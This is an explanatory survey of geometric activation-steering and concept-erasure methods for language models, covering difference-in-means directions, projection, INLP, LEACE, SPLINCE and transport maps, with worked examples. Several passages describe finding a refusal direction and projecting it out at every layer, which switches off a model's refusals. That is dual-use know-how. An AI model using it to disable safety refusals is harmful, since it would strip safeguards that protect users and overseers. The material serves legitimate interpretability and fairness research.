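# Geometric methods for steering the internal representations of language models

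## Concept directions and removal by projection

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, leaving its trained weights unchanged. Researchers use it to make a model more truthful, shift its tone, switch its refusals on or off, and find out which internal quantities drive a behaviour. Most steering techniques treat a concept as one direction in a high-dimensional space, and either add that direction to the model's internal state or remove it. Geometric methods edit the same state but take more of its shape into account, such as how the data spread out and whether a concept lies along a curve.

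### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the state after layer ℓ (leaving aside some rescaling) is

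h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into model internals, describes it as a shared communication channel because whatever an early layer adds remains available to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

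An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. Each activation is a point in a space of that many dimensions, with the usual distances and angles. The individual entries usually mean little. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so a concept may lie along any direction. Work on steering therefore looks for directions more than for single neurons.

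### Estimating a concept direction

The usual way to find a direction needs only two sets of prompts and some averaging. For refusal, one set holds requests that the model refuses and the other holds matched requests that it answers. The researcher runs them all, records the activation at one chosen layer (often at the last token of the prompt), averages within each set, and subtracts:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered), v = r / ‖r‖

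Dividing r by its length ‖r‖ gives a unit vector v, which keeps only the direction of r. The whole procedure is called the difference-in-means method. Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and phrasing, and keeps whatever differs systematically between the sets, including differences unrelated to the concept. If the refused requests also happen to be longer or ruder, v will partly represent that difference too.

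Early versions were even simpler. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over many pairs, which became the common method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as simple and well supported. Researchers typically try several layers and keep the one that works best on held-out prompts, which tends to be near the middle of the model.

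Some other estimators separate the two sets as well as the difference in means does, but few are more stable when data are scarce. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction on each half of its data and compared the two by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine of 0.82. Two directions fitted by regularised regression on the same items had a cosine of only 0.29, and they separated the test items no better on average.

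### Addition and projection

With v in hand there are two standard edits. Addition moves every activation by the same amount:

h' = h + a·v

The number a is the steering strength; a positive value pushes the concept up and a negative one pushes it down. Projection deletes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h' = h − (v·h)v

Here v·h is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Because v has length 1, v·h measures how far the activation h extends along v.

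Suppose activations have only three entries, and their average is (5, 6, 4) for refused prompts and (2, 2, 4) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation h = (4, 2, 7) has the value 0.6×4 + 0.8×2 + 0×7 = 4 along v. Adding −2v gives (2.8, 0.4, 7), whose value along v is 2. Projection subtracts 4v, which is (2.4, 3.2, 0), and leaves (1.6, −1.2, 7), whose value along v is 0.6×1.6 − 0.8×1.2 = 0. The third entry stays at 7 in both cases because the third entry of v is 0. In a real model, nearly every entry of v is nonzero, so either edit slightly changes nearly every entry of the activation.

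Projecting out a direction at a single layer may not be enough, because any later layer can add it back into the residual stream, so researchers usually repeat the projection throughout the model. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the standard procedure, due to Arditi and colleagues (2024), as acting on all token positions and all layers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the projection at three points within every layer so that no component can write to the direction. As a control, it also deletes a direction that had failed its validation tests. If this changed the behaviour too, the edit would be disturbing the model generally rather than removing a specific mechanism. In a similar check in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, deleting a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in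 one split of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Deleting the fitted direction removed most, but not all, of that behaviour.

### Pushing, setting and removing

"Steering" can mean increasing or decreasing a behaviour, holding a concept at a chosen value, or removing the concept. The two standard edits serve some of these aims better than others.

Addition pushes. It takes no account of how much of the concept is already present, so an activation that barely expresses refusal moves exactly as far as one that is full of it. Projection brings every activation to zero along v, but it offers no way to choose another value, a limit that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. To set a value c, one can project first and then add c·v:

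h' = h − (v·h)v + c·v

A second activation, k = (1, 0.5, 3), starts with a value of 1 along v and makes the differences visible.

| Aim | Edit | Result for h (starts at 4) | Result for k (starts at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push down by 2 | add −2v | (2.8, 0.4, 7), value 2 | (−0.2, −1.1, 3), value −1 |
| Set to 2.8 | project, then add 2.8v | (3.28, 1.04, 7), value 2.8 | (2.08, 1.94, 3), value 2.8 |
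| Delete along v | project | (1.6, −1.2, 7), value 0 | (0.4, −0.3, 3), value 0 |

The value 2.8 is the component along v of the average answered prompt, (2, 2, 4). An activation set to 2.8 along v therefore resembles, in this one respect, the activation for an ordinary request that the model answers. Projection instead sets the component to zero, which is not guaranteed to be a typical value.

"Removal" can mean erasing a concept or stopping a behaviour. Erasure, in the technical sense, means editing activations so that nobody can read the concept from them any longer. The table also shows that success at one does not establish success at the other. After the push, h and k are still 3 apart along v, so anyone who could tell them apart before still can, though the behaviour may have faded. Setting gives every activation the same value along v, which wipes out the information there, but the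 behaviour may be at full strength if that value is high. Arditi and colleagues produced something close to this when they projected out the refusal direction and then added the original difference vector r back in, which made the model refuse again.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why such crude edits work is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The idea grew out of a 2013 finding about word vectors that the vector for "king" minus that for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though gender were a fixed offset that could be added to any word. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are.

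Under the strong version an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions φ₁, φ₂ and so on:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each weight α measures how strongly a concept is present. If this is right, steering is easy, because adding a·φ₁ raises α₁ by a and leaves the other weights unchanged. Projecting out φ₁ removes the first term, and nothing else if the other directions are perpendicular to φ₁. If φ₂ is not perpendicular to φ₁, projection also removes α₂(φ₁·φ₂)φ₁, which is part of the second concept. Models probably cannot keep all their directions perpendicular, because they seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

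Removal by projection is attractive in practice because it needs only one vector and little computation. A single projection on a vector of 4,096 entries takes about 8,000 multiplications, while the model performs billions to process the same token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, which adjusts a model by further training. Barez and colleagues report that simple vectors reliably change refusal, helpfulness and style, although a direction found on one task or model may fail on another.

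It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, and researchers have found that some concepts, such as days of the week, are represented as circles instead. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can only be judged true or false for a specified model, layer, concept and set of data. Their best example is a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When researchers used a linear method to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, they got only 62–75% right. When they instead read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model had encoded the information linearly, but by player rather than by color.

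That experiment used a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes w·h + b and classifies the concept as present when the result is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the vector w and the number b, and w can also serve as a concept direction. More complex probes can detect concepts that no linear boundary separates, but a probe that is flexible enough may also learn patterns that the language model itself doesn't represent. One common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and measure how much better the real one does.

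High probe accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues call these two questions formation and use. Only an intervention, such as one of the edits above, can show whether the model uses the information.

### Straight lines and curved surfaces

If some concepts lie along curves, editing an activation along a straight line can produce one that ordinary text never would. A few terms from geometry help explain this, and all of them can be illustrated on a globe.

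The surface of the Earth is a manifold, a curved space that looks flat from close up. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best approximates the manifold there, roughly like a street map of one town. The approximation gets worse farther from that point, so the map can't be extended across an ocean. A metric assigns a length to each small move, and that length may depend on place and direction. For example, if the metric is hours on foot instead of kilometres, a stretch of swamp is longer than the same stretch of road. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under the chosen metric.

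Adding a vector to an activation moves it in a straight line. If the activations for the values of a concept form a curved surface, known as a concept manifold, a straight line between two of them can leave that surface and pass through a region where ordinary inputs produce no activations, which researchers call off-manifold. Similarly, a straight tunnel from the North Pole to the equator would be about 1,900 km underground at its midpoint, while a geodesic, the shortest path along the surface, stays on the surface throughout.

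The choice of metric raises a separate problem, even where nothing is visibly curved. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that additive steering treats steps of equal length as having the same effect in every direction. In practice, one small step may barely change the model's predictions while another of the same length badly disrupts them.

### Two requirements

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) say that the common challenge in all steering is to balance its effect against the model's general usefulness. For removal, this means eliminating the behaviour without changing anything else.

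It is trivial to remove a concept or to preserve everything else if an edit does not have to do both. Setting every activation to zero removes any behaviour, along with the model's ability to respond to its input, and an edit that does nothing preserves everything. Erasures are therefore measured for both leakage and collateral change. Leakage is how far above chance a newly trained probe can still predict the concept after an erasure. The probe must be new because an edit can make the old one fail while leaving the information in another direction. Leakage does not directly measure behaviour, which needs its own tests. Collateral change is any effect on concepts, behaviours or abilities that the edit was not meant to alter. It is harder to measure than leakage because nobody can list in advance everything that should stay the same.

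## What projection leaves behind and what it damages

Deleting one concept direction also weakens every concept whose direction is not perpendicular to it, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Let v be the unit direction to delete and u the unit direction of a concept that should survive. Their dot product r = u·v is the cosine of the angle between them. Projection turns u into

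u' = u − r·v

which has length √(1 − r²). That is 0.8 when r = 0.6 and only 0.31 when r = 0.95. The effect on later layers can be larger, because u' no longer points along u. A layer that reads the concept by taking a dot product with u gets u·u' = 1 − r², which is 64% of the original signal at r = 0.6 and about 10% at r = 0.95.

Ordinary projection subtracts (v·h)v from h. An oblique projection subtracts (a·h)v instead, where a is a different vector with a·v = 1, so it still maps v to zero. If a is also perpendicular to u, the oblique projection leaves u unchanged.

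Oblique projection amplifies some vectors. Applied to the vector u − r·v from above, it keeps u and sends v to zero, so the result is u, which has length 1. The input had length √(1 − r²), so the projection stretches it by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.25 at r = 0.6 and 3.2 at r = 0.95. Any unrelated content along the same line grows by the same factor. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives this factor as a lower bound for every linear map that removes v and keeps u, and shows that a map can attain it.

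When u and v point in exactly opposite directions, no linear map can remove one and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues built this case into 30 small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Each compressed 16 features into 4 dimensions, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions along the same axis. Deleting B's direction reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, a more refined linear erasure method described below, did little better, with an error of 0.044.

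Training can also produce such pairs. When Samanta and colleagues learned the directions through training instead of fixing them, features A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs if they could occur together freely, and in 116 of 240 under the strongest restriction on their co-occurrence. The restriction also changed how often each feature appeared, so co-occurrence may not be the only cause.

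### The wrong neutral value

In the earlier three-entry example, the average value along v is 7.8 for refused prompts and 2.8 for answered prompts. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall average is 5.3. Projection sets every activation's value along v to 0, so the overall average moves by 5.3. This is more than the distance of 5 between the two groups, and it leaves the average 2.8 below that of the answered prompts.

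Setting the component to a chosen value instead of zero avoids this. Such an edit is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. A value of 5.3 keeps the overall average unchanged, which suits erasing information. A value of 2.8, the average for answered prompts, suits switching refusal off. Leakage is the same either way, because the two edits differ only by a shift that is identical for every activation.

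Projecting out a direction affects the computation in later layers. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that plain projection made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

### What one direction leaves readable

Suppose a model places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right. A researcher who takes the horizontal axis for the weekday direction and deletes it leaves only the heights:

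| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The edit has not erased the day of the week, because all seven heights differ. Even a linear probe can still tell the days apart by cutting the vertical line into seven intervals. The task is harder, since Tuesday and Wednesday are now 0.19 apart instead of 0.87, and noise in a real model would cause some confusion.

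Deleting the vertical axis as well would remove what is left of the concept, but also everything else the model stores in that plane. The linear repairs to projection are largely attempts to find every direction that carries the concept while deleting as few directions as possible.

### Repeated projection

The most direct repair is to keep projecting until nothing is left to find. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

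1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project out the probe's weight vector, so that this probe becomes useless.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, using thousands of words with male, female or neutral associations. Before INLP, a linear probe separated the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds, probe accuracy was 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

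One round of projection is not enough because of how the probe finds its direction. The probe is a support vector machine, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* finds the widest gap between two groups. The points nearest the gap determine its position, and most of the others have no influence. Removing the probe's direction closes the gap, but most of the points in the two groups may still lie apart.

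The later rounds do a lot of damage because each one deletes at least one more dimension, and a probe uses whatever helps it predict the label, including features that merely correlate with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the method can fail for this reason. INLP had seemed to improve the word embeddings, because their agreement with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvement by deleting random directions, so the removal of gender can't explain it.

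### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a single projection along the difference between the two class means, the same vector that difference-in-means steering uses. This mean projection worked as well as INLP against linear probes, though INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. A nonlinear probe still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection, compared with 85.0% after INLP.

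*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that explains why one projection can be enough. No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which includes the usual training losses. Convexity implies that a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, the probe gives the same output at every class mean, so constantly guessing that output would do at least as well as the probe.

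Mean projection makes the two means equal, so it meets the condition. The standard refusal projection also meets it, but only at the layer and on the data used to compute the means. When researchers fit a direction at one layer and delete it at every layer, the theorem gives no guarantee for the other layers.

### LEACE

Many edits can make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept, let d be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The formula is

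h' = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ), where W = Σ^(−1/2)

Here W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, and P is the ordinary projection onto the line along Wd. (If Σ has no inverse, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse.)

An example with two-entry activations shows each step. Let μ = (0, 0) and d = (6, 4), and let the two entries vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The activation to edit is h = (10, 0).

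1. Whiten: divide the entries by 10 and 5. Now h becomes (1, 0) and d becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.
2. Project: the component of (1, 0) along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, so the part that carries the concept is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48).
3. Unwhiten: multiply by 10 and 5, which gives (3.6, 2.4).
4. Subtract: (10, 0) − (3.6, 2.4) = (6.4, −2.4).

LEACE subtracts 0.6d from this activation, while mean projection would subtract 1.15d and leave (3.08, −4.62). LEACE subtracts less because the first entry varies so widely anyway that a value of 10 is weak evidence for the concept. For some other activations, LEACE subtracts more than mean projection. Averaged over the distribution, though, LEACE moves activations by a squared distance of 52, compared with 77 for mean projection.

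An ordinary projection sends each point to the nearest point on the plane perpendicular to d, but the class means can be equal without the activations lying on that plane. LEACE therefore uses an oblique projection onto a better plane.

For concepts with more than two classes, P covers all the whitened differences between class means. With seven weekday labels, LEACE would delete the whole plane of the circle. LEACE still deletes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an early transformer language model with 768-dimensional activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. A linear probe could still read some of the tags after INLP.

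LEACE does so little damage at one layer that it is practical to apply it at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit another eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model might not work, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

They then removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured how badly each model predicted text, in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL (spectral attribute removal). SAL uses ordinary projection and is equivalent to mean projection for yes-or-no concepts. The error with SAL was higher than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency, without context. Deleting the same number of random dimensions left the error at 0.69.

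Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech, and that the gap between SAL and LEACE is collateral change. LEACE may also have caused some collateral change. It raised the error on Pythia 6.9B to 3.57, above the 2.66 obtained by predicting from token frequencies alone, and the experiment cannot separate the loss of the concept from damage to everything else.

### What the guarantee leaves out

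The weekday circle shows how a nonlinear probe can recover a label after LEACE. Suppose the label is whether the day is Monday. The class means then differ only along the horizontal axis, which LEACE deletes. Monday's height and the average height of the other six days are both 0, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Yet the rule "Monday if the height is between −0.2 and 0.2" is right every time. A small neural network could easily learn this rule, and so could the later layers of a language model, which are also nonlinear.

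Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose that, along some axis, ten activations without the concept have the value 0, while nine with the concept have the value 1 and a tenth has −9. Both groups have a mean of 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 activations correctly. Such outliers are a known weakness of methods based on means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also designed a version that uses a multidimensional median, but this median takes too much computation to find exactly in the hundreds of dimensions that embeddings have.

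The guarantee also covers only the fitting data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a probe might fail to detect gender across a whole dataset but still detect it among nurses alone. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is unavoidable whenever the erased concept is statistically associated with a task the edit should preserve. In their example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube.

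Suppose 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of patients without a tube have a collapsed lung. If the tube made no difference to the average activation within each diagnosis, the average for patients with a tube would be an 80:20 mix of the averages for patients with and without a collapsed lung, and the average for patients without a tube would be a 20:80 mix. These mixes are equal only if the two diagnosis averages are equal, in which case no linear probe can detect a collapsed lung. So an edit that gives patients with and without a tube the same average activation must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube linearly readable within at least one diagnosis.

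In tests on image models, He and colleagues found the predicted leftover after LEACE in every model. Their variant of LEACE equalises the means within each diagnosis rather than overall. It recovered most of the task accuracy lost under LEACE, and within each diagnosis it left the tube about as readable as LEACE did. However, it allows the tube to be guessed from the diagnosis. The experiments on language models are only suggestive, but the algebra applies to any activations. If refusal correlates with violent topics, for example, an eraser that equalises refused and answered prompts overall must either sacrifice the linear signal for violence or leave refusal readable among prompts of the same kind.

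### Protecting a chosen task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, ask how an eraser can protect one particular task. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), adds a constraint to LEACE. If e is the difference between the class means for the task, the linear part P of the edit must satisfy

P·d = 0 and P·e = e

LEACE imposes only the condition on d. SPLINCE uses the edit that moves activations least among those that satisfy both conditions. For labels with more than two values, the conditions apply to the covariance between activations and labels.

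The extra constraint often makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained without regularisation on the edited activations makes the same predictions whether the edit used LEACE, SPLINCE or SAL. All three methods delete the same directions, so their results differ only by an invertible linear transformation, which the new classifier can undo. The choice of method matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it does in steering.

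They tested this case at the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They aimed to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Each figure below is the factor by which one unit of a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no influence.

| Model | Influence | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
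| Llama 2 7B | stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE keeps more factual influence than LEACE in every model, but in both Llama 2 models that influence rises to more than one and a half times its original value. This increase is itself a collateral change, so preserving a covariance evidently does not keep the model's use of it the same.

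Like other oblique projections, SPLINCE can also stretch activations. If d and e have a cosine of 0.95, it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 3.2, and if they are parallel, it has no solution. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that preserving task information can distort activations, and that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where most steering takes place.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures the overlap between concepts by erasing one with LEACE and recording how far a probe's score for another falls. It then trains a transformation that reduces the overlap before any erasure. On classification tasks, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage. The method requires labels for every concept it is meant to protect, and SPLINCE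 likewise protects only the task it is given.

### Comparing the erasers in BERT

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares INLP, mean projection and LEACE for amnesic probing, which erases a property from a model's activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, and the erasure removed nothing else, the model was using that property.

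One study erased three grammatical properties from BERT: a word's role in the sentence (41 labels), its detailed part of speech (45 labels) and its broad part of speech (12 labels). For each property, the study trained a new linear probe and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, it repeated the word test after deleting the same number of random directions.

Before any edit, the probes were 77%, 90% and 92% accurate on the three properties, and BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. (This is high because the model could see the word in question.) Always guessing the most common label would score 11.4%, 13.2% and 31.8%. The results, in percent, were:

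| Property | Eraser | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Words correct | Words correct, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence role | INLP | 779 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 14.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 14.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 16.7 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 16.3 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
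| Broad part of speech | INLP | 240 | 33.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 24.1 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 25.9 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

All three erasers reduced the probes' accuracy to roughly chance. INLP nearly destroyed the model in two of the three cases, and random deletions did even more harm, so we can't learn anything about grammar from its results there. Mean projection and LEACE hurt word prediction much more than random deletions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses these properties. The same pattern appeared when BERT had to fill in hidden words instead, a harder task on which it scored 57% before editing.

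LEACE kept more words correct than mean projection in every comparison, by 3 to 7 points, while the probes did about equally well after either method. The extra loss under mean projection therefore probably comes from collateral changes to the activations. The edited activations also stayed closer to the originals under LEACE, with an average cosine of 0.89 to 0.95, against 0.80 to 0.91 under mean projection. After INLP, the cosine was 0.31 for sentence role and 0.37 for detailed part of speech.

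Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then added the correct labels back to the edited activations and measured word prediction again. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE for all three properties. After INLP it reached 97% for broad part of speech, but only 92% for detailed part of speech and 87% for sentence role, so for those two properties INLP had removed something that adding the labels did not restore.

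The table reports single runs on one small model, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated runs gave similar results. INLP is also sensitive to random initialisation. It passed the random-deletion control in the original amnesic-probing experiments, though it failed it here. In those experiments, for detailed part of speech, random deletion left 56% of words correct and INLP left 12%.

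### Where linear erasure is exact

If two groups of activations have the same shape and differ only by a shift, LEACE erases the concept completely. Once the means coincide, the two distributions are identical, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. Mean projection also achieves this, but it moves the activations further.

The last layer is another favourable case. A language model turns its final activation into token scores with a linear map (after some rescaling), and a classifier built on top of a model is often linear too. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last-layer activations for short biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations,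 accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

LEACE takes little compute because it needs no iterative training, only means and covariances that a program can accumulate while the model runs. In the BERT tests, it was about a hundred times faster than RLACE, an earlier eraser that learns its projection by gradient descent. RLACE came close to the same result.

However, groups of activations can differ in more than their means. If activations from refused prompts range from −3 to 3 along some axis and those from answered prompts only from −1 to 1, both groups can average 0, in which case LEACE will leave that axis unchanged. A probe that measures distance from zero will then identify every refused prompt whose activation lies outside the narrower range.

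## Mapping one distribution of activations onto another

LEACE matches only the means of two groups of activations, while transport methods match more of their distributions. The source group contains activations that accompany a behaviour, such as toxic writing, and the target group contains activations from text without it. The edit moves the source distribution onto the target and leaves the target unchanged.

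Many maps can move the toxic activations onto the target distribution. Sending each activation to a random point in that distribution would scramble everything else the activation encodes. Optimal transport instead picks the map that minimizes the average squared distance the activations move. This assumes that an activation keeps more of its other content when it moves less.

### The map between two Gaussians

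For single numbers, the optimal map preserves order: the lowest source value goes to the lowest target value, the median to the median, and so on. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this gives

T(x) = m₂ + (s₂/s₁)(x − m₁)

Suppose the source has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. A value of 4 is two standard deviations above the source mean. The map sends it to 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is two standard deviations above the target mean. Difference-in-means steering adds 3 to every value, so it sends 4 to 7, which is four standard deviations above the target mean. If the target is Gaussian, only about one draw in 30,000 is that high, so the shift puts the activation where the target has almost no points.

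For whole activations, covariance matrices replace the standard deviations:

T(h) = μ₂ + A(h − μ₁), where A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

The matrix A stretches and shrinks the source cloud so that its covariance becomes Σ₂. If both covariances equal Σ, the middle factor is (Σ²)^(1/2) = Σ, the outer factors cancel it, and A is the identity matrix. The map then reduces to T(h) = h + (μ₂ − μ₁), so adding the difference of means is the optimal map between two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance.

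### Matching mean and covariance

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formulas without assuming that the activations are Gaussian. Among affine edits that make the means match, the one that changes the source activations least adds the difference of means. If the covariances have to match too, the smallest edit is the map above.

The theorem behind LEACE also applies to linear probes whose inputs include products of pairs of activation entries. Once two distributions have the same mean and covariance, such a probe cannot achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. The distributions can still differ in other ways unless both are Gaussian.

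Singh and colleagues also explain that erasure may be unsuitable for reducing toxicity, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might write more toxic text. Transport instead moves the model's activations toward those associated with harmless text.

They tested the maps on short biographies by moving activations for men onto those for women, then training a linear classifier to predict professions. For Llama 2 7B, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly was 0.143 before editing, 0.133 after LEACE, 0.139 after matching means and 0.085 after matching covariances as well. Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.3%. Matching covariances also gave the smallest gap for BERT and GPT-2. But in a test on dialect bias it did no better than matching means alone, so its benefit depends on the concept.

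The results on toxic text are harder to interpret. Matching the means reduced the share of toxic completions from GPT-2 Large from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances reduced it to 9%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first map and 30.7 with the second. The second map reduced both toxicity and fluency more, which could also happen if it changed the activations by a larger amount.

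Fitting the full map takes a lot of data, because the covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With only a few hundred sentences and one activation from each, most directions would have no measured spread, so Σ₁ would have no inverse. Singh and colleagues reduced their Llama activations to 768 dimensions before fitting the map.

### One map per coordinate

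Linear-AcT, a method from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoids the covariance matrix by treating every coordinate separately. It averages each sentence's activations over its tokens. For each coordinate it then sorts the source values x and the target values y, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line ωx + β by least squares:

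ω = Σ(xᵢ − m₁)(yᵢ − m₂) / Σ(xᵢ − m₁)², β = m₂ − ωm₁

With source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 4.5, 5, 5.5, ω is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and β is 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. The line then maps 4 to 6, as the Gaussian map did.

The method stores two numbers per coordinate, and these can be merged into nearby linear layers, so the edit adds no computation at run time. The edit's strength λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full map), and λ = 0.5 would send 4 to 5. Linear-AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, in order, with the edits to earlier layers already applied, as concept scrubbing does with LEACE.

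Its successor, LinEAS, uses the same kind of map but trains the maps for all layers together by gradient descent (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*). The loss sums the squared differences between the sorted edited values and the sorted target values over every layer and coordinate. Training can therefore adjust an early map to account for its effect on later layers.

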